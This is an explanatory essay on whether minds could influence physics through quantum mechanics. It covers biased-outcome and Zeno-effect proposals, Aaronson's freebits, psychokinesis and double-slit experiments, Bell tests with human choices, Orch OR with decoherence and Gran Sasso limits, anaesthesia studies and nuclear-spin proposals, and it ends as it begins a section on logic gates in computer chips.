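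Many physicists dismiss consciousness-caused collapse because it is dualist, while many philosophers dismiss dualism because physics leaves no gap for a mind to fill. Each field relies on the other, so neither reason works against someone who accepts both dualism and consciousness-caused collapse. However, consciousness could cause collapse without making any particle in a brain more likely to move where the mind wants it.

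### Minds that bias outcomes

In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a mind changes the probabilities of quantum outcomes. When an impulse reaches a synapse in the cortex, the synapse often releases no neurotransmitter. Beck and Eccles suggested that release depends on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. They thought that an intention briefly raises the probability of release at many synapses together. They argued that the mind would not have to supply any energy, because it changes only a probability.

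The numbers show why the idea is attractive. Suppose that 1,000 synapses on a neuron receive an impulse and each has a 25 per cent chance of release. About 250 will release, give or take 14. If an intention raises the chance to 30 per cent, the number rises to 300, which the neuron could hardly miss. But the change would not be hard for a physiologist to find either. Distinguishing 30 per cent from 25 at a single synapse, at three standard errors, takes about

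$$\frac{9\times0.25\times0.75}{0.05^2}=675$$

impulses. Recording that many is practical in a slice of brain tissue, but the experiment that would matter is the same measurement in a person who is deciding whether to move.

The physicist Dejan Dimitrijević defended a more general version in a 2020 paper on causal closure. He argued that the usual case for completeness works only against mental forces that accelerate particles, as Newton's forces do. A mind might instead alter the probability distribution over a living system's states, and so redistribute energy and momentum without changing the totals. Its influence would appear as unexpected correlations between processes in different neurons, which he thought physicists could look for.

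Dimitrijević is right that a calorimeter would not detect such a mind. But his proposal still conflicts with completeness, as does Beck and Eccles's, because it makes the chance of a physical event depend on something that isn't physical. Both proposals replace the Born rule with something like Carroll's $f(\psi_a,M_a)$ and predict frequencies that the quantum state does not give. Chalmers and McQueen mention a restricted version, in which perception obeys the Born rule but the experience of choosing favours more intelligent actions. They don't find it especially attractive, though they think present evidence arguably allows it.

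Biased outcomes could also conflict with relativity. Take two entangled particles whose measurements always agree, each giving 0 or 1 with equal chance. Alice measures one of them, and Bob measures the other far away. If Alice's mind can make 0 come up 51 per cent of the time, and the results still agree, then Bob also gets 0 51 per cent of the time. With enough pairs, he could tell whether she was trying to bias the results, before light from her laboratory reached him. The Born rule prevents this, since it makes Bob's frequencies independent of anything Alice does to her particle. A defender of biased outcomes must therefore either accept faster-than-light signals or explain why the bias disappears when the particles are entangled. The second option is awkward for a theory of brains, because particles in a brain constantly become entangled with their surroundings.

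### Minds that choose when to measure

The physicist Henry Stapp tried to give the mind more influence while keeping the Born rule for each measurement. According to Chalmers and McQueen, he added a process he called asking a question of nature, in which the observer's mind selects what to measure. The outcome is then random. Stapp treated the selection as basic, with no further explanation.

Stapp then used the Zeno effect, which had been a fatal problem for the simplest collapse theory. Suppose a pattern of brain activity would start a movement if it lasted a second, but would normally turn into a different pattern in that time. A mind could hold the pattern in place by repeatedly asking whether it is still there. Stapp identified this rapid questioning with mental effort.

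For a system with two states that would change completely from one to the other in a second, the chance of finding it unchanged at every one of $n$ evenly spaced measurements is

$$P=\left[\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right)\right]^n$$

| Measurements in one second | Chance that the pattern is still there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

Every measurement outcome obeys the Born rule, yet the mind has raised the chance of the movement from zero to 98 per cent by measuring more often. If physical causes don't determine how often the mind measures, they don't determine the chance of the movement, and physics is not complete. This proposal predicts that some brain patterns should last longer during mental effort than their physical interactions would allow.

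Textbook quantum mechanics leaves the choice of measurement to the experimenter for convenience, so Stapp couldn't use that omission to show that he breaks no law. In 1990 William Itano and colleagues demonstrated the Zeno effect in beryllium ions, using laser pulses as the measurements. The pulses worked because their interactions with the ions recorded the ions' state. A brain state's surroundings constantly record it in the same way, through decoherence, so a mind's extra measurements would matter only if they came faster than those interactions.

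### Freedom without new laws

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson looks for an opening in the starting conditions of the universe, which the laws of physics do not determine. He begins with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put odds on the possibilities. Quantum randomness isn't like this, because anyone who knows the quantum state can use the Born rule to calculate exact odds. But some particles, perhaps including photons left over from the early universe, may be in states that nobody could ever know. Aaronson calls a two-state system of this kind a "freebit".

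Because of the no-cloning theorem, no one can learn a freebit's state by making copies and experimenting on them. Suppose a machine could copy both basic states, turning $|0\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|1\rangle|1\rangle$. Because quantum evolution is linear, it would turn the superposition $|0\rangle+|1\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle+|1\rangle|1\rangle$, which is an entangled pair rather than two separate copies of the original. Measuring the original gives one result and destroys the rest of the information.

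If a freebit reached a brain and affected whether an ion channel opened, the person's decision might depend on it. Nobody could then predict the decision, even probabilistically. Aaronson also suggests that a decision made today might help determine which initial state the universe had, among the many that fit every existing record.

In Aaronson's proposal, every particle obeys the known laws, including the Born rule. The chance of each event still depends on a physical state, even though nobody can know that state. Physics therefore remains complete, and the evidence against dynamical strong emergence has no bearing on the proposal. For the same reason, a mind has no power under the proposal that the particles lack. Weather also amplifies tiny disturbances and might be just as unpredictable. Aaronson answers that such unpredictability may be necessary for freedom but is not sufficient for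 it.

### How small a bias an experiment can find

Aaronson's proposal and consciousness-caused collapse both leave the frequencies of ordinary outcomes alone. A mind that biases outcomes should show up in a long enough run. For an event with a 50 per cent chance, the standard error of the measured frequency after $n$ trials is $0.5/\sqrt n$. A bias of size $\varepsilon$ equals three standard errors when

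$$\varepsilon=\frac{3\times0.5}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{2.25}{\varepsilon^2}$$

| Bias away from 50 per cent | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 22,500 |
| 0.1 points | 2.25 million |
| 0.01 points | 225 million |

Even then the chance of detection, *d*, is only about a half, because random variation puts the result below three standard errors as often as above it. Raising *d* to about 98 per cent takes nearly three times as many trials. Every tenfold reduction in the bias multiplies the number of trials needed by a hundred, so a believer can always propose a bias too small for existing data to detect, although a smaller bias is also less useful to the mind that produces it.

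### Can one person tell that another has looked?

Hall, Kim and colleagues (1977) reported the best-known direct test of consciousness-caused collapse in *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication*. Two counters registered decays from one radioactive source. An observer beside one counter tried to send a message to a second observer, who was watching the other counter, by looking at the first counter or looking away, but no message got through. Bierman (2003), in *Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function*, reports that the second observer had to guess whether the first had already seen each decay, and was right exactly half the time.

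This result is weaker evidence about collapse than it seems. Even if the first observer's glance collapses the state, the second observer sees a decay with the same probability as before, because collapse under the Born rule leaves that probability unchanged. As Bierman notes, the experiment could succeed only if a brain can somehow sense whether a state has already collapsed. For Chalmers and McQueen's theory, *d* was close to zero.

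Bierman adds that the second counter lagged the first by only a few microseconds, far too little time for the first observer to become conscious of anything. In his own version, he used a one-second delay and recorded electrical activity from the second observer's scalp instead of asking for guesses. Thirty volunteers gave usable data, and each heard a beep for each of 120 decays. For about half of the decays, another person had already seen a flash.

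Bierman compared ten peaks in the brain signal and found that three differed between the two conditions at the usual 5 per cent level. He calculated that the probability of three or more doing so by chance was just over 1 per cent. This assumes the peaks were independent, but several came from the same electrodes within a fraction of a second, so one stray fluctuation could affect more than one of them. The rooms also had no shielding against sound or electromagnetic signals, although Bierman thought leaks were an unlikely explanation. He considered the result too weak to establish that consciousness causes collapse, and planned a control experiment with a non-quantum source of random events.

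### Willing a random number

Parapsychologists have often tested whether people can bias random events by wishing. In many of these tests, a participant tries to make an electronic random-number generator produce more ones than zeros, or the reverse. In *Examining psychokinesis*, Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller (2006) combined 380 such studies and found a statistically significant but very small overall effect, with much larger effects in small studies than in large ones.

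Selective publication could explain why larger studies report smaller effects, even if nobody can influence the outcomes. A study of 100 numbers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a result must be about 10 points from 50 per cent to count as significant. With 10,000 numbers, one point is enough, and with a million, a tenth of a point. If researchers tend to publish significant results and leave the rest unpublished, the published effects will shrink as the studies grow. In a computer simulation, Bösch and his colleagues found that such a bias could in principle explain their results.

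Science News' *From Mind to Matter* reports that the largest studies each used tens of millions of numbers. By the formula above, ten million would reveal a bias of about 0.05 percentage points. Dean Radin, a parapsychologist at the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California, and colleagues replied that the high-speed generators in large studies interfere with the effect, and that the small studies found something real. That could be true, but it would mean that the effect doesn't occur in the studies best able to detect it, which is also what one would expect if there were no effect.

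Wilson and Shadish, in *On Blowing Trumpets to the Tulips*, argue that it is nearly impossible to draw any conclusion from these studies. They also deny that statistical significance alone would make a tiny effect important.

All these participants were trying to influence a machine. Beck and Eccles supposed that a mind acts on its own synapses, which doesn't imply that it can affect a circuit across the room. The random-number studies are therefore good evidence against a general power of minds to influence quantum events by more than a few hundredths of a point, but weak evidence against a power limited to a person's own brain.

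### Attention and the double slit

Radin has also claimed that attention affects light. In his experiments, a laser shines through two slits and a camera records the interference pattern. A computer tells the participant when to direct attention towards the apparatus and when to relax. Radin and colleagues reported that attention reduced the measured intensity by about 0.001 per cent.

A foundation that had helped pay for the original work commissioned a stricter test, which Radin himself ran. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) describe the design in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*. They chose the analysis in advance and kept the data coded until they had finished it. The test had 10,000 trials in eight groups of 1,250. In four groups a participant concentrated or relaxed in various orders, and in the other four the apparatus ran through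 the same sequence with nobody there.

The trials with participants did not confirm the original effect, but one of the groups without a participant showed a significant shift of about 0.01 per cent (*p* = 0.021). Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the method produces false positives of the kind Radin had taken for an effect of consciousness.

Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020), in a commentary with the same title, objected that this was one result among eight comparisons. In their *Response* (2020), Walleczek and von Stillfried said that the commentary misrepresented their method and statistics. They had argued in the original article that no correction for multiple comparisons was needed, because each comparison tested its own hypothesis on its own data. Radin's side has a point, because even with a perfect apparatus, the chance that at least one of the four empty-room groups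 would reach a *p*-value of 0.021 is about 8 per cent, and the chance of at least one among all eight groups is about 16 per cent. The false positive is therefore only modest evidence that something is wrong with the apparatus.

But the same figures show that the experiment was too insensitive to detect a very small effect. A shift of 0.01 per cent was about two standard errors, so an effect of 0.001 per cent would be about a fifth of one. If every group was equally noisy, finding such an effect at three standard errors would take about 275,000 trials per group instead of 1,250. The replication therefore rules out a large influence of attention on the light, but is little evidence against the tiny one that Radin claimed. It still undermines confidence in the claim, because an effect so far below the noise is hard to distinguish from drift in the equipment.

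Radin has since tried again with 47 people chosen for their experience in focusing attention, who used custom-made optical devices. In *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (2025), he reports that the combined data supported none of his three preregistered hypotheses. A further analysis, which Radin called exploratory, found that interference declined while people watched a signal from the device, with an extremely small *p*-value. The value of that analysis depends on whether the same decline, predicted in advance, appears in new data.

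Even a positive result would not support Wigner's idea. Collapse removes interference when it reveals which slit the light passed through. A signal based on the pattern's brightness does not reveal the slit, so a theory that keeps the Born rule gives no reason to expect that seeing the signal would change the pattern.

### Human choices in Bell tests

In a Bell test, experimenters send one of two entangled particles to each of two stations. Each station measures its particle in one of two ways, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Call the possible results $A$ and $A'$ at one station, and $B$ and $B'$ at the other. If every particle carries its answers with it, and nothing travels faster than light, then in each run

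$$A(B+B')+A'(B-B')=\pm2$$

because one bracket is always zero and the other is +2 or −2. The average over many runs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows up to $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, and experiments agree with quantum mechanics. The reasoning assumes that the choice of measurement is independent of the answers that the particles carry. Experimenters normally leave that choice to random-number generators, which are physical devices and might share a hidden cause with the particles.

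Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, let people choose the measurements instead. About 100,000 volunteers played an online game that rewarded them for entering unpredictable ones and zeros. Their 97,347,490 choices set the measurements in 13 experiments at 12 laboratories, most of them on 30 November 2016. The volunteers chose 0 about 52 per cent of the time and switched digits about 64 per cent of the time. The test can tolerate these departures from randomness as long as the choices are independent of the particles. The results strongly contradicted the idea that particles carry predetermined measurement results.

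If human choices had made entangled particles behave in a more ordinary way, the BIG Bell Test experiments might have detected the effect. But light can cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds, which is less time than a person takes to press a button, so information about each choice could have reached both stations before the measurement. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) adds that most of the 13 experiments needed further assumptions.

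The physicist Lucien Hardy wants to close the gap in time. If the world is deterministic, no influence travels faster than light, and each station can use the other's earlier state to predict which measurement it will make, then the particles could reproduce the results of quantum mechanics perfectly. A mind outside physics would prevent this, because nothing in the earlier physical state would predict its choices. The average would then fall to 2 or below, but only when people chose the measurements at the last moment.

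In *Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment*, Hardy (2017) suggests placing the stations about 100 kilometres apart, with about 100 people at each end. Electrodes on their scalps would switch the settings, because pressing a button takes too long. Light covers 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, and a choice is fresh only until light could carry news of it to the other end. If each person made three choices a second, each end would have a fresh choice about a tenth of the time. Both ends would have one at once about 1 per cent of the time, and the experimenters would have to look for the effect in that part of the data.

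Hardy thinks quantum theory is very unlikely to fail, but says that if it did, the natural explanation would be a form of mind–matter dualism. Two years earlier, in *Bell inequalities with retarded settings* (2015), he wrote that he more or less fully expected quantum theory to hold even with human choices. Even if quantum theory held in his experiment, a mind might still bias quantum events inside its own brain, because the participants would only choose what to measure and would not try to influence the results.

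## Experiments on quantum processes in the brain

Quantum mechanics governs the chemistry of the brain, as it does all chemistry. Some theories of mind also require brains to preserve particular quantum states, such as superpositions or entanglement, long enough to affect what neurons do. According to *What is quantum biology?*, a 2026 overview, it is still an open question whether living things use such states on a large scale.

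The best-known theory of this kind is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Wigner had suggested that consciousness causes collapse. Penrose and Hameroff instead propose that collapse happens by itself and a moment of experience comes with it.

### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

Penrose began with Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. He argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding cannot consist of following rules, and no computer could reproduce it. Since computers can in principle simulate the known laws of physics, he looked for a law they could not simulate. Critics reply that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent rules, and that human reasoning may well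 be inconsistent.

Penrose thought the new law would involve gravity. A mass in a superposition of two places would curve spacetime in two ways at once. He argued that the two geometries share no exact standard of time, which makes the superposition unstable. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently reached the same estimate of how long it lasts. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it as

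$$\tau=\frac{\hbar}{E},\qquad E=\frac G2\int\!\!\int\frac{\delta\rho(\mathbf r)\,\delta\rho(\mathbf r')}{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r'|}\,d^3r\,d^3r'$$

Here $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds, $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant, and $\delta\rho$ is the difference in mass density between the two arrangements at each point. $E$ is the gravitational self-energy of that difference, roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. Heavier objects have a larger $E$ and collapse sooner.

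Hameroff proposed a place in the brain where this could happen. The theory then works as follows:

1. Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that act as scaffolding inside cells. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin, which can change shape.
2. In a neuron, many tubulins enter an entangled superposition of two shapes.
3. The superposition collapses after a time of about $\hbar/E$. The more tubulins take part, the sooner this happens.
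4. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and the shapes in which it leaves the tubulins affect how the neuron fires.

Ma and Wang's critical review, *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), explains how Penrose and Hameroff chose the time between collapses. In 1996 they set it at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second that many researchers associate with consciousness. $E$ is then about $4\times10^{-33}$ joules, which requires about 20 billion tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. In 2014 they switched to one collapse every $10^{-7}$ seconds, which requires about $10^{15}$ tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain.

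The only new physics in Orch OR is its collapse law, which depends on masses and positions and so applies to a speck of dust as much as to a microtubule. If Penrose is right, physicists will have to revise the laws for all particles, and the same revised laws will apply inside and outside brains. Orch OR is therefore not a case of dynamical strong emergence, even though it conflicts with present-day quantum mechanics. This holds even if, as Penrose proposes, no computer could predict the outcomes of collapse, provided that the same rule selects the outcomes outside brains.

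### How long a superposition could last

Gravity would have to act before decoherence did. Decoherence occurs when an object's surroundings carry away information about which of two states the object is in, making interference between the states unobservable. In a warm, wet brain, decoherence should happen very quickly.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. In that state, about a million sodium ions would each be on both sides of the neuron's membrane at once, in positions roughly 10 nanometres apart. One collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, because the molecule's quantum wavelength is only about 0.03 nanometres. With so many ions exposed to collisions, the superposition would last about $10^{-20}$ seconds. Even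 without collisions, the electric pull of nearby ions would destroy it in $10^{-19}$ seconds. A neuron takes at least $10^{-4}$ seconds to fire.

Henry Stapp replied in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that his theory relies on decoherence and does not need large superpositions to survive. That answers Tegmark's objection. Another objection is that if a mind holds a pattern of neural firing in place by measuring it faster than its surroundings do, then by Tegmark's figures it must make about $10^{20}$ measurements a second.

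Tegmark calculated a decoherence time of $10^{-13}$ seconds for microtubules. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accepted that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely but objected to his microtubule model. He had modelled a kink in electrical polarisation that travels along the tube, whereas in Orch OR the superposition is of tubulins in two shapes at once.

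| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A travelling kink | Two shapes of tubulin |
| Distance between the alternatives | 24 nanometres or more | About $10^{-15}$ metres, the size of an atomic nucleus |
| What nearby ions respond to | About 1,000 elementary charges | Tubulin's uneven charge distribution (its dipole) |
| Weakening of electric forces by the medium | None | Tenfold |
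| Time before decoherence | $10^{-13}$ seconds | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds |

Hagan and colleagues added that a gel of the protein actin sometimes surrounds microtubules and orders the water near them. If this kept stray ions ten times further away, the superposition could last a hundredth to a tenth of a second, long enough for the original theory.

They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, although cooling normally protects quantum states. The formula does fail at low temperatures, because it treats a nearby ion as free to spread out, which a frozen ion is not. But that is little reason to distrust it at body temperature. There, Tegmark used the smallest spread that quantum mechanics allows, which makes the superposition last longer.

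Most of the improvement in the reply comes from the tiny distance between the alternatives, $10^{-15}$ metres. A shift that small hardly counts as a change of shape. Even in a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, the positions of the nuclei are uncertain by about $5\times10^{-12}$ metres, thousands of times more. It is also hard to see how a neuron could respond to so small a difference.

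The calculation also uses the dipole of tubulin and a single nearby ion, while the theory needs 20 billion entangled tubulins. Entanglement makes their gravitational energies add up, but it also lets information leaking from any one tubulin end the superposition of all of them. If the surroundings disturb each tubulin independently, the superposition's lifetime shrinks by a factor of at least the square root of the number of tubulins, here about 140,000. This reduces the most favourable estimate from a tenth of a second to less than a microsecond. The 2014 version needs only $10^{-7}$ seconds but more tubulins, and the same reasoning gives a lifetime of about $3\times10^{-9}$ seconds. Penrose and Hameroff would need shielding that protects the whole network at once.

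Tegmark's paper didn't settle the matter for everyone who doubts Orch OR. In *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), Rosa and Faber concluded that decoherence rules out Orch OR but not every quantum theory of the brain. They also disagreed with parts of the reply by Hagan's group. Ma and Wang cite an experiment in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about $10^{-8}$ seconds, but that state was an electronic excitation moving along the protein, not a protein in two shapes at once. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (October 2026) still argued for measuring coherence in microtubules directly.

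### The search for radiation from collapse

The most direct test of gravitational collapse would be to put a small mirror in a superposition of two places and measure how long interference survives. Penrose and three colleagues proposed such an experiment, but nobody can yet isolate a mirror well enough. An indirect test is possible if one adopts Diósi's detailed theory of how collapse happens, in which random jolts continually shake every particle. This shaking would make charged particles give off faint radiation.

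Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation that such collapse might produce. They ran a germanium detector inside copper and lead shielding for about 62 days at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where rock overhead blocks almost all cosmic rays. In the energy range they analysed, the detector recorded 576 events, compared with the 506 they expected from ordinary radioactivity. They did not consider the excess convincing evidence of collapse.

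What this rules out depends on how widely the theory spreads each particle's mass. If particles were exact points, $E$ would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so a theorist must smear the mass over some distance $R_0$. A smaller $R_0$ means faster collapse and more radiation. For the Gran Sasso detector, the expected number of events is

$$\frac{1.8\times10^{-29}\ \text{m}^3}{R_0^3}$$

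Penrose suggested setting $R_0$ to the natural quantum spread of the nuclei, which is $5\times10^{-12}$ metres in the cold germanium. With Diósi's dynamics, that value predicts about 144,000 events, so Donadi and colleagues could easily exclude it. They also excluded any $R_0$ below $5.4\times10^{-11}$ metres. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector containing tonnes of liquid xenon, has since raised the lower limit to $4.5\times10^{-10}$ metres, which is wider than most atoms.

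Curceanu and colleagues, including Diósi himself, stress that his theory is still possible with a larger $R_0$, as are versions in which the jolts contain few high frequencies and so produce less radiation. Penrose's formula for the collapse time has not been tested on its own, because he never specified a process that would produce radiation.

Derakhshani and colleagues examined the consequences for Orch OR in 2022. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) is a commentary on their work. The published limits allow a rough answer. Penrose and Hameroff calculated $E$ by treating nuclei as compact masses that move by their own width. If Diósi's dynamics is right, each nucleus's mass must be smeared over a region more than 100,000 times wider than that. Moving a nucleus by its own width then barely changes the mass density, so $E$ falls by a factor of more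 than a trillion, and a collapse that was supposed to take 25 milliseconds would take centuries.

A defender could assume a bigger movement. Hagan and colleagues also considered a shift of the whole protein by a tenth of its radius, or about 0.2 nanometres. For each of the two halves of a tubulin, with mass $M$ and radius $r$, a shift of $s$ gives

$$E\approx\frac{GM^2s^2}{2r^3}\approx1.4\times10^{-48}\ \text{joules}$$

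Collapse in 25 milliseconds would then require about $10^{15}$ tubulins, which the brain has. But in their own formula, the time before decoherence is inversely proportional to the shift, so the large shift needed for gravitational collapse also speeds up decoherence. Without the protective gel, it would cut that time from at most $10^{-4}$ seconds to less than a billionth of a second.

Defenders of Orch OR can avoid the radiation limits by keeping Penrose's formula and dropping Diósi's dynamics. But Penrose's own method spreads each nucleus over a region far wider than the nucleus. If that method applies to tubulin, the $E$ for a shift of one nuclear width is still about a billion times smaller than Orch OR requires.

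### Anaesthetics, microtubules and light

Penrose and Hameroff make a prediction that biologists can test without detecting a superposition. They think anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by binding to oily pockets in tubulin. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* explains that their theory places its quantum states in these pockets. A drug that stabilises microtubules might therefore make animals harder to anaesthetise.

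Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tried this with eight male rats. They timed how long each rat breathed isoflurane before it could no longer turn itself over, a standard sign of unconsciousness. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. Seven of the eight took longer, and the experimenters timing them did not know which rats had received the drug.

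The weak point is that every rat had its control sessions before its drug sessions, so the rats might have grown used to the gas. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia. The main experiment was shorter, and Khan and colleagues calculated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay in it. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes 40 seconds. Giving half the rats dummy injections throughout would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

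The effect has some independent support. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study of mice by Li, You and colleagues broadly replicated it with other microtubule drugs. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the laboratory that did the rat experiment, calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation. Microtubules may well play a part in anaesthesia, but this would not show that they hold quantum states. Neurons also carry supplies to their synapses along microtubules, so a drug that alters them could, by ordinary chemistry, change how neurons communicate. Khan's team accepts that its results may be consistent with such explanations.

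Experiments with light bear more directly on the quantum part of the theory. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that glows under ultraviolet light. *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements on proteins in solution with calculations for larger structures. Free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4 per cent of the photons it absorbed, tryptophan in separate tubulins 6.8 per cent, and tryptophan in assembled microtubules 17.6 per cent. The calculations predict superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together and so more quickly than they would alone, in networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans. The measurements are consistent with this prediction, but they did not include networks as large as the microtubule bundles in the calculations.

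Anaesthetics also affect how far energy travels between tryptophans. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes experiments in which this distance in microtubules fell from 6.6 nanometres to 5.8 with isoflurane and 5.6 with etomidate. The experimenters suggested that the drugs change how the protein screens electric forces, which is ordinary physics.

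None of these experiments tests gravitational collapse. Their superpositions involve the energy of electrons, and hardly any mass moves, so $E$ is minute. The tryptophan measurements also used photons of about 4.4 electron volts, which is more than enough to break a bond between two carbon atoms, and very little such light exists inside a skull.

### Nuclear spins

Xenon is an anaesthetic even though it forms almost no chemical bonds. In 2018 Li and colleagues gave four groups of mice four isotopes of xenon, which have the same electrons but different nuclei. Two of the nuclei have spin, which makes them tiny magnets, and two do not. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* lists the concentration at which half the mice could no longer turn themselves over:

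| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105 ± 7% |

The isotopes with spin were about 30 per cent less potent. Mass is unlikely to explain this, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 per cent. The gap between the two pairs is also several times the stated uncertainties, although a concentration above 100 per cent must come from raised pressure or extrapolation. In 2024, *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* still described the result as needing confirmation.

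If the result holds up, known chemistry could explain it. Some reactions produce a radical pair, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. How the pair reacts next depends on whether the electrons' spins point in the same or opposite directions, and a nearby magnetic nucleus can change that. *Magnetic field effects in biology* discusses this mechanism for xenon, which blocks a receptor that neurons use to respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. The spins would affect consciousness by changing the rate of a reaction, as a drug does.

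The physicist Matthew Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, proposed a larger role for nuclear spins. He chose phosphorus because its nucleus has spin 1/2 and so doesn't respond to electric fields, which fluctuate constantly in a liquid and would soon spoil the quantum state of a nucleus with higher spin. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) describes the first stage of his proposal, in which an enzyme splits pyrophosphate into two phosphates whose phosphorus spins are entangled. Phosphates then join calcium ions to form Posner molecules, clusters of nine calciums and six phosphates that shield the spins.

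Two neurons could take up Posner molecules that are entangled with each other. According to *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025), the spins would affect how readily the molecules bind together and break up. When they break up, they release calcium, which makes a synapse release neurotransmitter, so the two neurons would tend to fire together. As with Alice's and Bob's particles, this correlation could not carry a message from one neuron to the other.

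Fisher thought that the spins could stay entangled for a very long time by the brain's standards, but later calculations conflict on whether Posner molecules are symmetrical enough to protect them for even a second. Ma and Wang found no direct observation of entangled spins in a Posner molecule, inside or outside a living body. They also describe a mouse experiment that Chen and colleagues published in 2020. Removing calcium from the fluid around the brain deepened anaesthesia, and adding it back reversed this. Magnetic calcium-43 should have disturbed the phosphorus spins, unlike non-magnetic calcium-40, but the two worked equally well. Lithium isotopes do seem to differ in their effects on animals' behaviour, but lithium influences neurons in many ways that don't involve Posner molecules.

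Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez have made the boldest claim about living human brains. In 2022, they scanned awake volunteers with a magnetic resonance sequence meant to suppress ordinary signals, found a signal in time with the heartbeat, and interpreted it as evidence of entangled proton spins. Blood flow and the pulsing of the brain might produce a similar signal, and the researchers and their critics disagree about whether the controls rule this out. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication.

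### What would count as strong emergence

Even if superradiance, radical pairs and entangled phosphorus all mattered in the brain, its behaviour would be weakly emergent. All three follow from the Schrödinger equation and the Born rule, applied to particles that behave the same way in a test tube. Neuroscientists would have to add quantum variables to their models, and an ordinary computer might be unable to run those models, but the particles and their laws would still determine what the brain does. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) casts doubt on Fisher's proposal and suggests that it would at most alter reaction rates in an otherwise classical network.

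Evidence for dynamical strong emergence would require a test like the one for ion channels in an awake person. Researchers would compare how long a spin or a tubulin keeps its quantum state in a dish with how long it does so in a conscious brain, and look for a difference that ordinary chemistry could not explain. None of the experiments so far has made that comparison.

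## What is known about the physics of computer chips

Engineers routinely check whether computer chips behave as physics predicts. They design a chip from the measured properties of its transistors, and they write a specification that gives the correct output for every instruction. Any difference between the chip's output and the specification is an error, which the manufacturer and its customers have financial reasons to find. Nobody has made the equivalent check on the parts of a conscious brain while the person thinks. Neurons have no specification, so a physiologist who sees a neuron fire unexpectedly can't easily tell whether an unknown force caused it or the model is incomplete.

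Chips are relevant to dynamical strong emergence because some people think that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If that consciousness were strongly emergent and affected what the computer did, some charge in the chip would have to move in a way that transistor physics does not predict.

### How a gate restores a voltage

A digital chip represents 0 as a voltage near zero and 1 as a voltage near the power supply's. The simplest logic gate, the inverter, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Its two transistors act as switches. A low input connects the output to the supply, and a high input connects it to ground. Because the output voltage comes from the supply or ground rather than from the input, a slightly wrong input still gives an almost perfect output.

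Two inverters in a row form a buffer, which passes on the same bit with a cleaner voltage. The formula below has roughly the right shape for a buffer with a one-volt supply, though a real buffer switches more sharply:

$$V_{\text{out}}=3V_{\text{in}}^2-2V_{\text{in}}^3$$

| Starting voltage | After 1 buffer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | Practically 0 |
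| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 |

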